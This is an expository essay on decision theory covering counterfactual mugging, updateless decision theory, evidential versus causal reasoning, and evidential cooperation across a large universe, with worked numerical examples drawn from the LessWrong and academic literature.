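| Pay on tails | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, paying is clearly the better policy, but once the agent has seen tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. The agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed, so it could not commit to paying in advance, and it will never play again. Nesov adds that the coin may be deterministic, so the agent can't assume that another version of itself is collecting the prize in some other branch of a quantum universe.

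*Counterfactual Mugging*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, reports that refusing to pay is the right choice under two leading theories. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses an act for what it would bring about, and under evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the act that would be the best news. Once the coin has landed tails, paying brings about nothing good and isn't good news.

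*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game that has the same structure as the predictor case but may seem less fanciful. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and can choose to show it to Bob. Bob can't read her face but is good at working out how she plays. He states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars.

If Alice has a low card, showing it makes p equal to 0, so she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, p is always 0.5 and she always loses 25 cents. To follow the better policy, Alice should therefore give up 25 cents when she has a low card, for the sake of the high card she could have been dealt.

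### Updating as a change of utility function

An agent usually responds to an observation by updating. When it sees tails, it sets the probability of every heads world to 0 and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

The agent could make the same choices without changing its probabilities. It would keep its prior probabilities and adopt a new utility function U\*, which equals U in every tails world and a constant k in every heads world. Writing T for tails and H for heads, the new expected utility of an act a is

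E[U\* | a] = P(T) × E[U\* | T, a] + P(H) × E[U\* | H, a]

= P(T) × E[U | T, a] + P(H) × k.

If no act changes P(T), this is the updated expected utility multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so it ranks acts the same way. In the mugging, with k = 0, paying scores −50 and refusing scores 0, while after an ordinary update they score −100 and 0. Benja Fallenstein, who worked on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has examined this reading of updating, in which the agent stops caring what happens in the heads worlds rather than ruling them out.

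To see when this indifference is harmless, compare it with the original utility function under the same prior:

E[U | a] = P(T) × E[U | T, a] + P(H) × E[U | H, a].

Here a is what the agent does if it sees tails. If a does not affect what happens on heads, the last term is the same for every a and cancels. Updating is then an instance of the cancellation argument, with the excluded worlds as the background term. The argument requires additivity, which always holds here because an expectation is a sum over worlds.

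Most decisions meet the condition. What a walker would do on a wet day doesn't affect how a dry day goes, so a walker who sees rain can ignore the dry day. The predictor breaks the condition, because the last term is 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 if the agent would pay on tails and 0 if it would not.

Cara could drop the distant colony from her utility function once her ship had left, as long as nothing she did afterwards affected it. But in the mugging, the payment on heads depends on what the agent does after tails, even though the coin has already landed. So whether the agent can "affect" the heads world depends on whether it evaluates single acts, given what it has seen, or whole policies.

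### Updateless decision theory

An agent can avoid the problem by choosing a policy from its prior and then following it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this policy selection and trace versions of it to Gauthier (1994), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), and Meacham (2010). They note that updating is usually the best policy. When the two methods differ, policy selection does better as judged by the prior, because an agent using it can always copy an agent that updates but can also choose a better policy when there is one.

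In their example, a blackmailer can release a computer virus that would cost the blackmailer and a wealthy AI system $150 million each. The AI system can stop the virus by paying $100 million. The blackmailer can predict the system's behaviour and will release the virus only if the system would pay. Once the virus is out, the system loses less by paying than by refusing, but if its policy is to refuse, the blackmailer never releases the virus.

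*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) introduced the best-known theory of this kind, later called updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before any observation. Dai treats the agent as a program S, which receives all its memories and sensory data as an input X and must choose an output Y. The agent cares about how other programs run, one for each way the universe might be, and some of these programs call S as a subroutine.

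When S receives X, it looks for every place where those programs call it with that input. For each possible output, it works out how all the programs would run if S returned that output, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai's procedure has no step that sets a program's probability to 0. S can ignore a program that never calls it with input X, but only if what S would return also has no effect on how that program runs.

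Dai writes the mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If it would pay, it ends with $0 in the world where the predictor asks and $10,100 in the other, for an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it ends with $100 in both. The agent should therefore pay if the predictor is at least slightly better than chance. If the predictor is right with probability r, whichever policy the agent has, then compared with refusing, paying gains an average of $5,000 × (2r − 1) from the predictor's payout and loses an average of $50, so it is the better policy whenever r is above 0.505.

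Dai also shows that such an agent behaves like an ordinary learner when learning is useful. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. The agent wants the best average score over all 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could come out. Its answer after one red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with red, and in those orders four of the remaining nine balls are red. The best answer is therefore 4/9, which is also what updating would give.

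In this original version, the agent chooses an output only for the input it has received. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) also describes Dai's improved version, UDT1.1, in which the agent chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs.

### Choices that affect whether the chooser is there

Many people find an updating agent's answer in the mugging sensible, but Fallenstein has described cases in which updating goes wrong more obviously, because the choice affects whether the chooser is there to observe anything.

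In a milder version of one case, someone wakes in the year 2100 after a long suspension, and a predictor hands them a button that gives a painful shock. The predictor explains that it hands over the button only if humanity is flourishing and it predicted that the person would press it, or if humanity has died out and it predicted that they would not.

Pressing the button can't save humanity. But suppose the two fates were equally likely, a flourishing humanity is worth 1,000, the shock subtracts 1, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. A person who updates on having the button and treats their own choice as evidence reasons that humanity is 99% likely to be flourishing if they press it and 1% likely if they don't.

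| Method | Press | Don't press |
|---|---|---|
| Update on having the button | 989 | 10 |
| Keep the prior, but give worlds without the button utility 0 | 494.5 | 5 |
| Keep the prior and the original utility function | 499.5 | 500 |

Only the last method gives the right answer. Humanity's chances are 0.5 under either policy, and a policy of pressing adds a 0.5 chance of a shock. Indifference to worlds without the button fails in the same way as updating. It counts a flourishing world as a benefit of pressing when pressing puts the person in that world with the button, although the world would have flourished anyway.

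A causal decision theorist can also get this case right, by updating on having the button and then asking what pressing it would bring about. The table therefore counts against combining updating with evidential reasoning, not against every form of updating. But a causal decision theorist refuses to pay in the mugging.

The two-line derivation required that no act change the probability of the observation. That holds for the button, which appears with probability 0.5 under either policy. It fails in another of Fallenstein's examples, where a predictor creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button. If the agent's life is worth 10 and worlds without the agent have utility k = 0, the agent should press. Subtracting 20 from every utility should not change this, but if k stays at 0, life is worth −10 and the agent should not press. AIXI's preference between life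 and death reversed for the same reason when every reward fell by 1 but death stayed at 0. Ordinary updating contains nothing like k, so Fallenstein doubts that indifference to excluded worlds captures what people find attractive about updating.

### No promise to keep

Many people who would refuse to pay the predictor agree that they should have promised to pay, given the chance. According to LessWrong, the dispute is only about what to do without such a promise. Nesov describes a contract under which the agent owes a third party $1,000 if it refuses. Refusing would otherwise cost nothing, but under this contract paying the predictor $100 is cheaper, even after tails.

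One reply is that nobody can be the sort of agent that pays on tails without paying when tails comes up. A reader of Nesov's post offers a more familiar case. A sweepstake sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets remain, one of them the winner. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. The reader asks whether you would pay, and someone replies that you should, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Other readers point out that Bob is a friend from whom you may want similar favours, while the predictor will never return.

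These replies show that it is good to be disposed to pay, which the other side already accepts, but not that someone who has seen tails and is free to refuse has a reason to pay. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice's rationality by the policy it belongs to or by what it achieves from then on.

Suppose the predictor tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever had a reason to commit to paying. In 2010, Fallenstein concluded that one should refuse to pay in this case because there was never an opportunity to commit, but later gave up this view.

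The later argument concerns the people who would have grown up under a green sky. If the predictor can work out what they would choose without simulating them, their choices affect the actual world even though they never exist. These merely possible people would use the same argument as anyone who reasons "I have experiences, so I exist, so I can ignore the other world", and their using it would lead to a bad result in the actual world. The argument requires only that there is a fact about what possible people would choose, not that they are real. But it judges a way of reasoning by its results across both worlds, and someone who cares only about the actual world declines to judge it that way.

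### Indifference to worlds that are not real

A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) does not care about counterfactual worlds "when the real world has its own problems to fix", and thinks the only reason not to update is that it may help in the future. Someone with this view could commit today to paying in tomorrow's mugging and still refuse to pay in one whose coin has already landed.

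Updateless decision theory cannot show that these values are mistaken, since it takes the utility function as given. But it matters whether the values stay the same over time. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai describes an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. This agent refuses to pay the predictor, but before the toss it would want to prevent its values from changing. In the original game, it would pay any amount below $4,950 to do so.

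The instability also arises when the excluded people are real. In a comment on the post, an egoist is about to become two copies, one of which will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Beforehand, the egoist wants that copy to choose the 2 units, since either copy will be a continuation of the egoist. Afterwards, the copy takes the 1 unit for itself. An agent that notices this pattern could freeze its current values. Dai suggests that a human might instead regard the earlier changes in its values as mistakes and try to undo them, which would eventually remove the selfishness altogether.

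Chris Leong and the LessWrong user Cousin_it independently devised a variant in which ignoring excluded worlds leaves an agent with less money in the actual world. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays either way ends up with $9,900 for certain. An agent that considers only worlds matching the coin flip it has seen refuses either way and ends up with nothing.

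This is good evidence against always ignoring excluded worlds, but an agent can accept it and still refuse to pay in the original mugging. An agent that expects to make the same choice on either side can pay in the variant because doing so benefits it in the actual world, whereas in the original, paying on tails brings a benefit only on heads.

Dai has also considered caring less about excluded worlds without ignoring them. If a dollar in the heads world counts w times as much as a dollar in the tails world, an agent that has seen tails should pay when w × $10,000 is greater than $100, so when w is above 0.01. If the prize were only $101, a fully updateless agent would still pay, but an agent with w below about 0.99 would refuse.

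This view fits the intuition that an enormous prize can justify a small sacrifice while a profit of a dollar can't, but it does not remove the instability. With a prize of $150, the policy of paying has an expected value of $25 before the coin toss, but an agent with w = 0.5 refuses after tails because it then values the prize at $75, less than the $100 payment. The view also needs a rule for how w changes over time. If w halves with every further observation, the agent will pay the original predictor after six observations (w is then about 0.016) but not after seven (about 0.008), so the answer depends on how one counts observations.

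### Where the prior comes from

The calculation in favour of paying uses a probability of 0.5 for heads, although the agent knows that the coin landed tails. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where that 0.5 comes from. For a fair coin, the natural answer is that the agent would have given heads this probability before the toss. A commenter on *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* accepts equal concern for the two worlds if the problem stipulates it, but otherwise does not see where it would come from.

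The problem is harder if the 10,000th digit of pi replaces the coin. The predictor asks for money if the digit is even and pays out if it is odd. Someone who has never calculated the digit may think both equally likely. But if the digit is even, it could never have been odd, and an agent that had already calculated it would have given odd a probability of 0. The verdict therefore depends on how much of its knowledge the agent sets aside when it chooses its policy.

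Whether the agent should pay also depends on which predictors its prior includes. A reader of Nesov's post imagines a second predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. Suppose an agent will meet the second predictor with probability p and the first with probability 1 − p. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent has to use the p from its prior even after it has met the first predictor. Other readers reply that the second predictor is far less likely than the first once the first has appeared, but this reply relies on the update in dispute.

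An agent that follows its prior can also keep paying long after it learns that it lost the toss. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, the predictor returns a week later, explains that it is using the same coin toss, and asks for another $100. The prior probability of heads is still 0.5, so the calculation is unchanged. If the predictor returns every week for a year, the agent pays $5,200 in total. Judged by the prior, this is still an excellent policy, because an agent that paid every week would have received $520,000 on heads. Someone who finds the weekly payments absurd has a reason to doubt the first one too.

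Demski and Garrabrant consider updateless decision theory an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but point out that it makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation. A realistic agent is smaller than its world and has to think of new possibilities over time, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to choose the whole policy. The agent that simplified its utility function before discovering the magnet had the same limitation.

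A participant in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) accepts that an agent should be updateless if it has a given prior and only wants to maximise expected value by that prior. But the participant sees other reasons against updatelessness, including the risk that agents with different fixed priors will fail to coordinate. The case for keeping excluded worlds in a utility function is therefore strongest when the prior is as uncontroversial as the odds of a fair coin.

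### Whether updateless agents need expected utility

All these calculations assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Scott Garrabrant doubts that the standard arguments for this apply to updateless agents. Those arguments use the independence axiom. If an agent prefers A to B, the axiom requires it also to prefer a gamble that gives A on heads and C on tails to one that gives B on heads and the same C on tails. The usual defence is that once the coin lands heads, C can no longer happen, so an agent that had chosen the gamble with B would want to change its mind. Garrabrant objects that this defence assumes the agent stops caring about the tails worlds when it sees heads, whereas an updateless agent still cares about them.

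Suppose a parent has one sweet and two children, Ada and Ben. The parent thinks tossing a coin for the sweet is better than giving it to either child outright. This violates the axiom, because a gamble between two equally good results should be no better than either. Ada wins the toss. A parent who updates on this result compares giving her the sweet with tossing again, and prefers to toss again. The same thing happens after every toss, so the parent never hands over the sweet. An updateless parent compares whole policies, sees that a second toss would make the procedure no fairer, and gives Ada the sweet.

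Garrabrant suggested that an updateless agent could start from any complete ranking of gambles, whether or not it satisfies the axiom, and choose the policy that leads to the gamble it ranks highest. Nesov replied that an agent that chooses only one policy has no other choices for that one to be consistent with. He thought the lack of any account of consistency was a flaw in updatelessness no less serious than the one Garrabrant had found in expected utility. The mugging doesn't violate the axiom, because what the agent receives on heads depends on what it would do on tails, so the two gambles have no C in common.

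If Garrabrant is right, excluded worlds may matter even without a predictor. They cancelled in ordinary decisions because an expectation is a sum over worlds, but a ranking that violates independence need not be such a sum. The parent is right to give Ada the sweet only because Ben could have won it, and nothing the parent does after the toss can change whether he could have.

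## Distant agents whose choices match one's own

It is disputable whether the agent in the mugging can affect a world it has ruled out. A similar question arises about distant people who do exist. Suppose a civilisation beyond the cosmic event horizon reasons much as people on Earth do. No signal will ever pass between the two, but a choice on Earth is some evidence of what the other civilisation chooses in the same position. Causal and evidential decision theory treat this evidence differently, so they differ on whether an agent can drop the other civilisation from its utility function.

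### Two kinds of probability

Causal theory judges an act by its effects, and evidential theory judges it as news. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, write both theories as rules for maximising expected value. The utility U(o) of each outcome o is the same in both, but the probabilities differ:

causal expected value of a = Σ P(a ⇒ o) × U(o),

evidential expected value of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

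Here a ⇒ o means "if the agent did a, o would happen", and P(o | a) is the probability of o given that the agent does a.

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about a version of Newcomb's problem, the standard test case. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B contains either ten doses or none. An agent can take B alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has filled B only if she predicted that the agent would take B alone. Given that the agent takes B alone, it can expect to save 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and given that it takes both, 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1. An evidential theorist therefore takes B alone. A causal theorist takes both boxes, because the contents of B are already fixed and taking both saves one more life whether B is full or empty.

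The same split applies to the background term W when it depends on a region that no signal can reach. Under causal theory, each state of that region has the same probability whatever the agent does, so W cancels. Under evidential theory, the gap between acts a and b is

E[V | a] − E[V | b] + E[W | a] − E[W | b],

and the last two terms cancel only if the expected value of W is the same given either act.

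Not every statistical link between acts and outcomes counts as evidence for the person choosing. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of replies to common objections, discusses Susan, who believes that a hidden condition causes both smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. It would be silly for her to give up smoking just to avoid bad news. The usual defence of evidential theory is that once Susan knows she wants to smoke, her choice tells her nothing more about the condition. Someone might similarly argue that once we know our own desires, our choices tell us nothing more about distant agents. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, replies that those agents resemble us not only in their desires but also in how they respond to them, so the choice itself still provides evidence.

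Causal theory has awkward cases too, including one by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In it, P is the proposition that the past was such as to cause you to take the second of two bets. The first bet wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. The first bet is better whether or not P is true, and nobody can affect the past, so Ahmed argues that a causal theorist must take it. But everyone who takes the first bet loses $1, because P is false of them, and everyone who takes the second wins $1.

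### Forests and cathedrals

Suppose two civilisations can never interact. One values forests and the other values cathedrals, wherever in the universe they are. Each has 100 units of resources, and spending x units on either goal produces √x units of value, because each further unit of resources does less good. A civilisation that spends everything on its own goal produces 10 units of what it values and nothing for the other. If it splits its resources equally, it produces √50, or about 7, for each side. The totals for the forest lovers are then:

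| | Cathedral lovers build only cathedrals | Cathedral lovers compromise |
|---|---|---|
| **Forest lovers plant only forests** | 10 | 17 |
| **Forest lovers compromise** | 7 | 14 |

The forest lovers gain 3 by planting only forests, whatever the other side does, so under causal theory they should never compromise. Let q be the probability that the cathedral lovers compromise given that the forest lovers don't, and q + d the probability given that they do. Under evidential theory, compromising is worth 7 + 7(q + d) and planting only forests is worth 10 + 7q. The forest lovers should therefore compromise when 7d is greater than 3, or d is above about 0.43. For example, if q is 0.2 and d is 0.6, compromising is worth 12.6 and planting only forests is worth 11.4.

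Forest lovers who had dropped the distant region from their utility function would compare 7 with 10 and never compromise, however large d was. This does no harm to causal theorists, who would have planted only forests anyway. But two civilisations of evidential theorists who think alike would each end up with 10 instead of 14.

Neither civilisation can ever observe what the other does. Under causal decision theory, neither can affect the other's choice, so an agent could drop distinctions about that choice from its utility function on either ground. Under evidential decision theory, an agent can affect the other's choice but still can't observe it. Similarly, Savage's cook can affect whether a good egg is wasted, but after throwing an egg away unexamined, the cook never learns whether it was good.

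### Cooperation across a large universe

A d of 0.43 is a lot to expect of two civilisations that evolved separately. With more participants, weaker links can be enough. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a game in which 20 people who think alike each receive a letter. Each can either give every other participant $2 or keep $5, and they can't communicate. Each ends up with $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone keeps. Keeping is better whatever the others do. But if one participant's decision to give raises by d the probability that each of the other 19 gives, that participant's expected receipts rise by $38 × d, which exceeds $5 when d is above about 0.13. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality.

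Oesterheld (2017) applies this reasoning to the whole universe in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. They can reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 to them, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, someone who cares about art lives in a world full of art and misery and could relieve the misery by giving up little. If the two think alike, the first person's generosity is evidence that the second will be generous too. Later authors call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

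The argument assumes a universe big enough to contain many agents, some of whom think about such problems the way we do. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any universe of this kind, including a single infinite space. The argument also assumes that the agents care about regions they will never see. Someone who cares only about their own galaxy gains nothing from what agents elsewhere do.

Oesterheld argues that a cooperator should help other cooperators even if they could never help it in return, because its choice also correlates with the choices of agents who can. To get the full benefit, all cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. Forest lovers who followed this advice would start to value cathedrals in their own region. They would be adding a distinction that their original utility function lacked, not dropping one.

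### A model of the bargain

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the compromise as a bargaining problem. Each of n agents lives in a separate part of the universe and has a type t, which covers its values and circumstances. Treutlein assumes that utilities are additive across regions, which rules out average utilitarians. The expected utility of an agent of type t is then

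u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t),

where u(t′, t) is the utility that an agent of type t′ produces for one of type t, p(t′ | t) is the probability that type t assigns to any other agent's being of type t′, and the sum is over all types.

If n is very large, the first term, which is what an agent produces for itself in its own region, is negligible beside what it expects from all the others. A compromise then benefits a type if its expected gain from other types is greater than its expected loss from its own type's concessions. If everyone shares the same values, there is nothing to trade. Suppose every civilisation loves either forests or cathedrals, a share p of them love cathedrals, and they all choose alike. The forest lovers benefit from the compromise when their expected gain, 7p, is greater than their expected loss, 3(1 − p), which is true when p is above 0.3.

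The gains shrink quickly as each type becomes less confident that the other exists. Suppose both types can choose any split of their resources, and each believes the other type makes up a share p of the remaining civilisations. At p = 1/2, the best symmetric deal is an equal split, which makes both types about 41% better off than without a deal. At p = 1/4, each type should spend only 10% of its resources on the other's goal, and the gain is about 5%. At p = 0.1, the gain is about 0.6%. Treutlein finds that the gain falls roughly with the square of p, because a rarer partner provides less help and receives less. If returns to resources diminish faster, as with a logarithm instead of a square root, the gains shrink more slowly.

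Treutlein proves that a compromise is efficient only if everyone maximises the same weighted sum of their utility functions, but his proof doesn't determine the weights. One suggestion is to rescale each utility function to a common spread and then add them up. Rescaling is also what let a football match change the commuter's choice of road. Treutlein objects that this method can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a deal. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal, because agents who can't communicate might all settle on it independently.

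Treutlein extends the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium to show that such a deal is consistent with evidential reasoning. A dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs about everyone's actions in which each agent's action has the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it. In ordinary game theory, agents who can never interact each pursue their own values. Treutlein proves that any outcome that is better than this for some agents and worse for none is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore a dependency equilibrium, but so are many other deals. Agents who settle on different deals may each make concessions that nobody returns.

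The Nash solution is also not always stable. A subgroup of agents can sometimes do better by making its own deal, and cooperation between two agents can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Treutlein shows that a stable deal always exists if the agents outside a breakaway group choose the efficient response that is worst for that group. If they go back to pursuing their own values instead, there may be no stable deal.

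### Whether correlated agents want different things

With many agents, the losses from compromise multiply as well as the gains. Suppose there are a million civilisations, half of which love forests and half cathedrals. When one forest-loving civilisation compromises, the probability that each cathedral-loving one does so rises by d₁, and each such compromise is worth 7 to the forest lovers. The probability that each of the other forest-loving civilisations compromises rises by d₂, and each of those compromises is a loss of 3. The civilisation's own loss of 3 is negligible, so it should compromise when 7d₁ is greater than 3d₂. The earlier threshold of 0.43 now applies to the ratio of d₁ to d₂.

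DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't, which is a reason to expect a low ratio. If d₁ is 0.001 and d₂ is 0.02, the ratio is 0.05 and the forest lovers should plant only forests.

*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (Buhler, 2023) explains why agents whose choices are correlated might also have similar values. Two agents' choices match only if the agents share a decision theory, form beliefs in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. Agents who meet all these conditions probably do so because they share something, such as genes, upbringing or design, that will also have shaped their values. Buhler asks whether Alice's choices after lunch are more likely to match her own choices before lunch or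 those of a random cooperator elsewhere in the universe. Most people would pick the earlier Alice, because she wants the same things.

Defenders of cooperation reply that weak correlations add up. If each of a million balls in a box has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains about 1,000 blue balls. Similarly, an agent with a tiny influence on each of a vast number of others has a large influence overall. This answers someone who thinks that all the correlations are weak, but not DiGiovanni, because adding more agents leaves the ratio of d₁ to d₂ unchanged. The same goes for Buhler's further claim that a change of mood could break the link even between two versions of Alice, which would make d₂ small as well.

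A better reply is that some trades need only a low ratio. In Oesterheld's example, the person who cares about suffering gives up 1 to provide 100. If others face similar choices and half of them share this person's values, a ratio above 0.01 is enough. DiGiovanni's objection is therefore strongest against deals like the one between the forest and cathedral lovers, where each side gives up nearly half of what the other gains.

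But the agent also has to know what its distant partners want, and Buhler doubts that anyone can. Helping the wrong values means giving something up for nothing in return, so he advises acting on one's original utility function. Distant agents will also face quite different options, which makes it unclear what a "matching" choice would be. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that they could all make the same abstract commitment, to do their best from now on for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with, which might make their situations more alike. Still, when the agent later has to decide whether to make a particular sacrifice, its choice is evidence mainly about others who face that sacrifice, and it is doubtful whether it is also evidence about who made the commitment.

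Suppose DiGiovanni is right, and take the extreme case in which an agent correlates only with agents who share its values and face the same choice. Its acts are still evidence about distant regions, so the background term doesn't cancel, but whatever is better in its own region is also better in the others. With N such agents and a correlation of d with each, the gap in value between two acts grows by a factor of 1 + Nd, and the better act stays the same. The agent can therefore drop the distant regions unless the size of the gap matters, as it does when the agent is unsure which decision theory is right.

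### Hedging between the theories

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruist who is unsure whether evidential or causal decision theory is right should usually act as an evidential theorist, even if causal theory seems much more likely. In the problem with the cure, evidential theory favors taking B alone by 8.8 lives, while causal theory favors taking both boxes by 1 life. An agent that is 1% confident in evidential theory and 99% in causal theory might weight these gains by its confidence. That gives 0.088 for taking B alone and 0.99 for taking both, so it takes both.

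If others face the same problem and tend to choose as the agent does, taking B alone is evidence that they save more lives too. This raises the stakes under evidential theory but not under causal theory, because the agent doesn't cause anyone else's choice. The evidential stakes have to grow by a factor of 11.25 before taking B alone is the better choice. If learning that the agent takes B alone raises the probability that each of the others does so by 1 percentage point, 1,025 others are enough, because 1 + 1,025 × 0.01 = 11.25.

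This version of the argument assumes only a finite universe with a long future. MacAskill and colleagues cite Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives, so the thousand or so people the argument needs might all live on this planet. Dropping these people from an agent's utility function can therefore change its choice even when it is 99% sure that causal theory is right. The agent takes B alone if it keeps 2,000 of them and both boxes if it drops them.

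Some agents may also tend to choose the opposite of what one chooses. If they were in the majority, evidential theory would favour taking both boxes, and an exact balance would leave the decision to causal theory. MacAskill and colleagues think that correlated agents are probably more common, since assuming otherwise would make the person choosing oddly special. They also answer the complaint that using one utility scale for both theories always favours the evidential side. They give an example in which an evil twin makes the same choices but does harm with the proceeds, which reduces the stakes under evidential theory to less than half of those under causal theory.

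The argument depends most heavily on hedging between decision theories, which has intuitive appeal. When one box is certain to contain only a stick of gum and another may contain a million doses, most people would leave the gum. If the certain box contains a million doses, and leaving it could gain only a stick of gum, most people would take both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues see hedging in both responses, but they leave open whether hedging is correct. An agent that is unsure between two decision theories may be equally unsure how to hedge between them, then how to hedge between ways of hedging, and so on without end.

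In an infinite universe, the argument becomes suspiciously strong. MacAskill and colleagues compare acts by their expected value within larger and larger regions centred on the agent. As the regions grow, the evidential stakes increase without limit while the causal stakes don't, so any confidence in evidential theory above zero, even one in a trillion, is enough for it to decide the choice. That seems a better reason to distrust this way of hedging than to act on a theory one thinks almost certainly false. Comparing acts by region is also flawed, as MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge, because the verdict can change if the same people, with the same welfare, are in different places.

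### Risk across many copies of a choice

The number of correlated agents matters to a risk-averse evidential theorist too. Wilkinson considers a choice between saving one person for sure and a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. The gamble saves 38/37 people on average, slightly more than the sure rescue, but a risk-averse agent may prefer the sure rescue. If the agent's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, the sure rescue has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble about 0.17.

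Now suppose the agent is one of many who face this choice independently and whose decisions match. An impartial agent cares about everyone they save, so it compares many sure rescues with many gambles. The more gambles there are, the closer their average result is likely to get to 38/37. With 100 agents, the sure rescues still score higher on the square-root measure, 10 against about 9.5. With 1,000, the gambles score higher, about 31.9 against 31.6. An agent that had dropped the other 999 from its utility function would choose the sure rescue, which is the wrong choice by its original utility function.

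If the number of correlated agents is finite, a sufficiently risk-averse agent would need more of them than exist before it preferred the gambles. An agent with the exponential utility function that let it ignore a known background would stay cautious however large that number was. Wilkinson's full conclusion assumes infinitely many correlated agents. The law of large numbers then makes it certain that the gambles do better than the alternative in every large enough region, so even the most cautious agent should prefer them. An evidential theorist would therefore have to be risk-neutral in moral choices.

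Wilkinson argues that the agent need only assign an infinite universe a probability of 0.01 or even 0.001. This works only if a small chance of an infinite gain outweighs a likely finite loss, and an agent whose utility has an upper limit can deny that. Wilkinson considers such limits implausible. But someone who already rejects bets on small chances of enormous gains will reject this one too, so for them the conclusion depends on how likely an infinite universe is.

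The gambles must also be sufficiently independent. Wilkinson allows them to be linked as long as the link fades with distance, and he thinks it normally would. That is reasonable for roulette wheels and rough seas, but some risks depend on a fact that is the same everywhere. Suppose each agent can save one patient with an old drug or try a new one, which has a 0.5 chance of saving three. If the new drug's success depends only on chemistry, it works for everyone or for no one. With n agents, the old drug saves n people for sure, and the new one saves 3n or none. By the square-root measure, the old drug has a value of √n and the new one an expected value of about 0.87√n, so the old drug is better however many agents face the choice.
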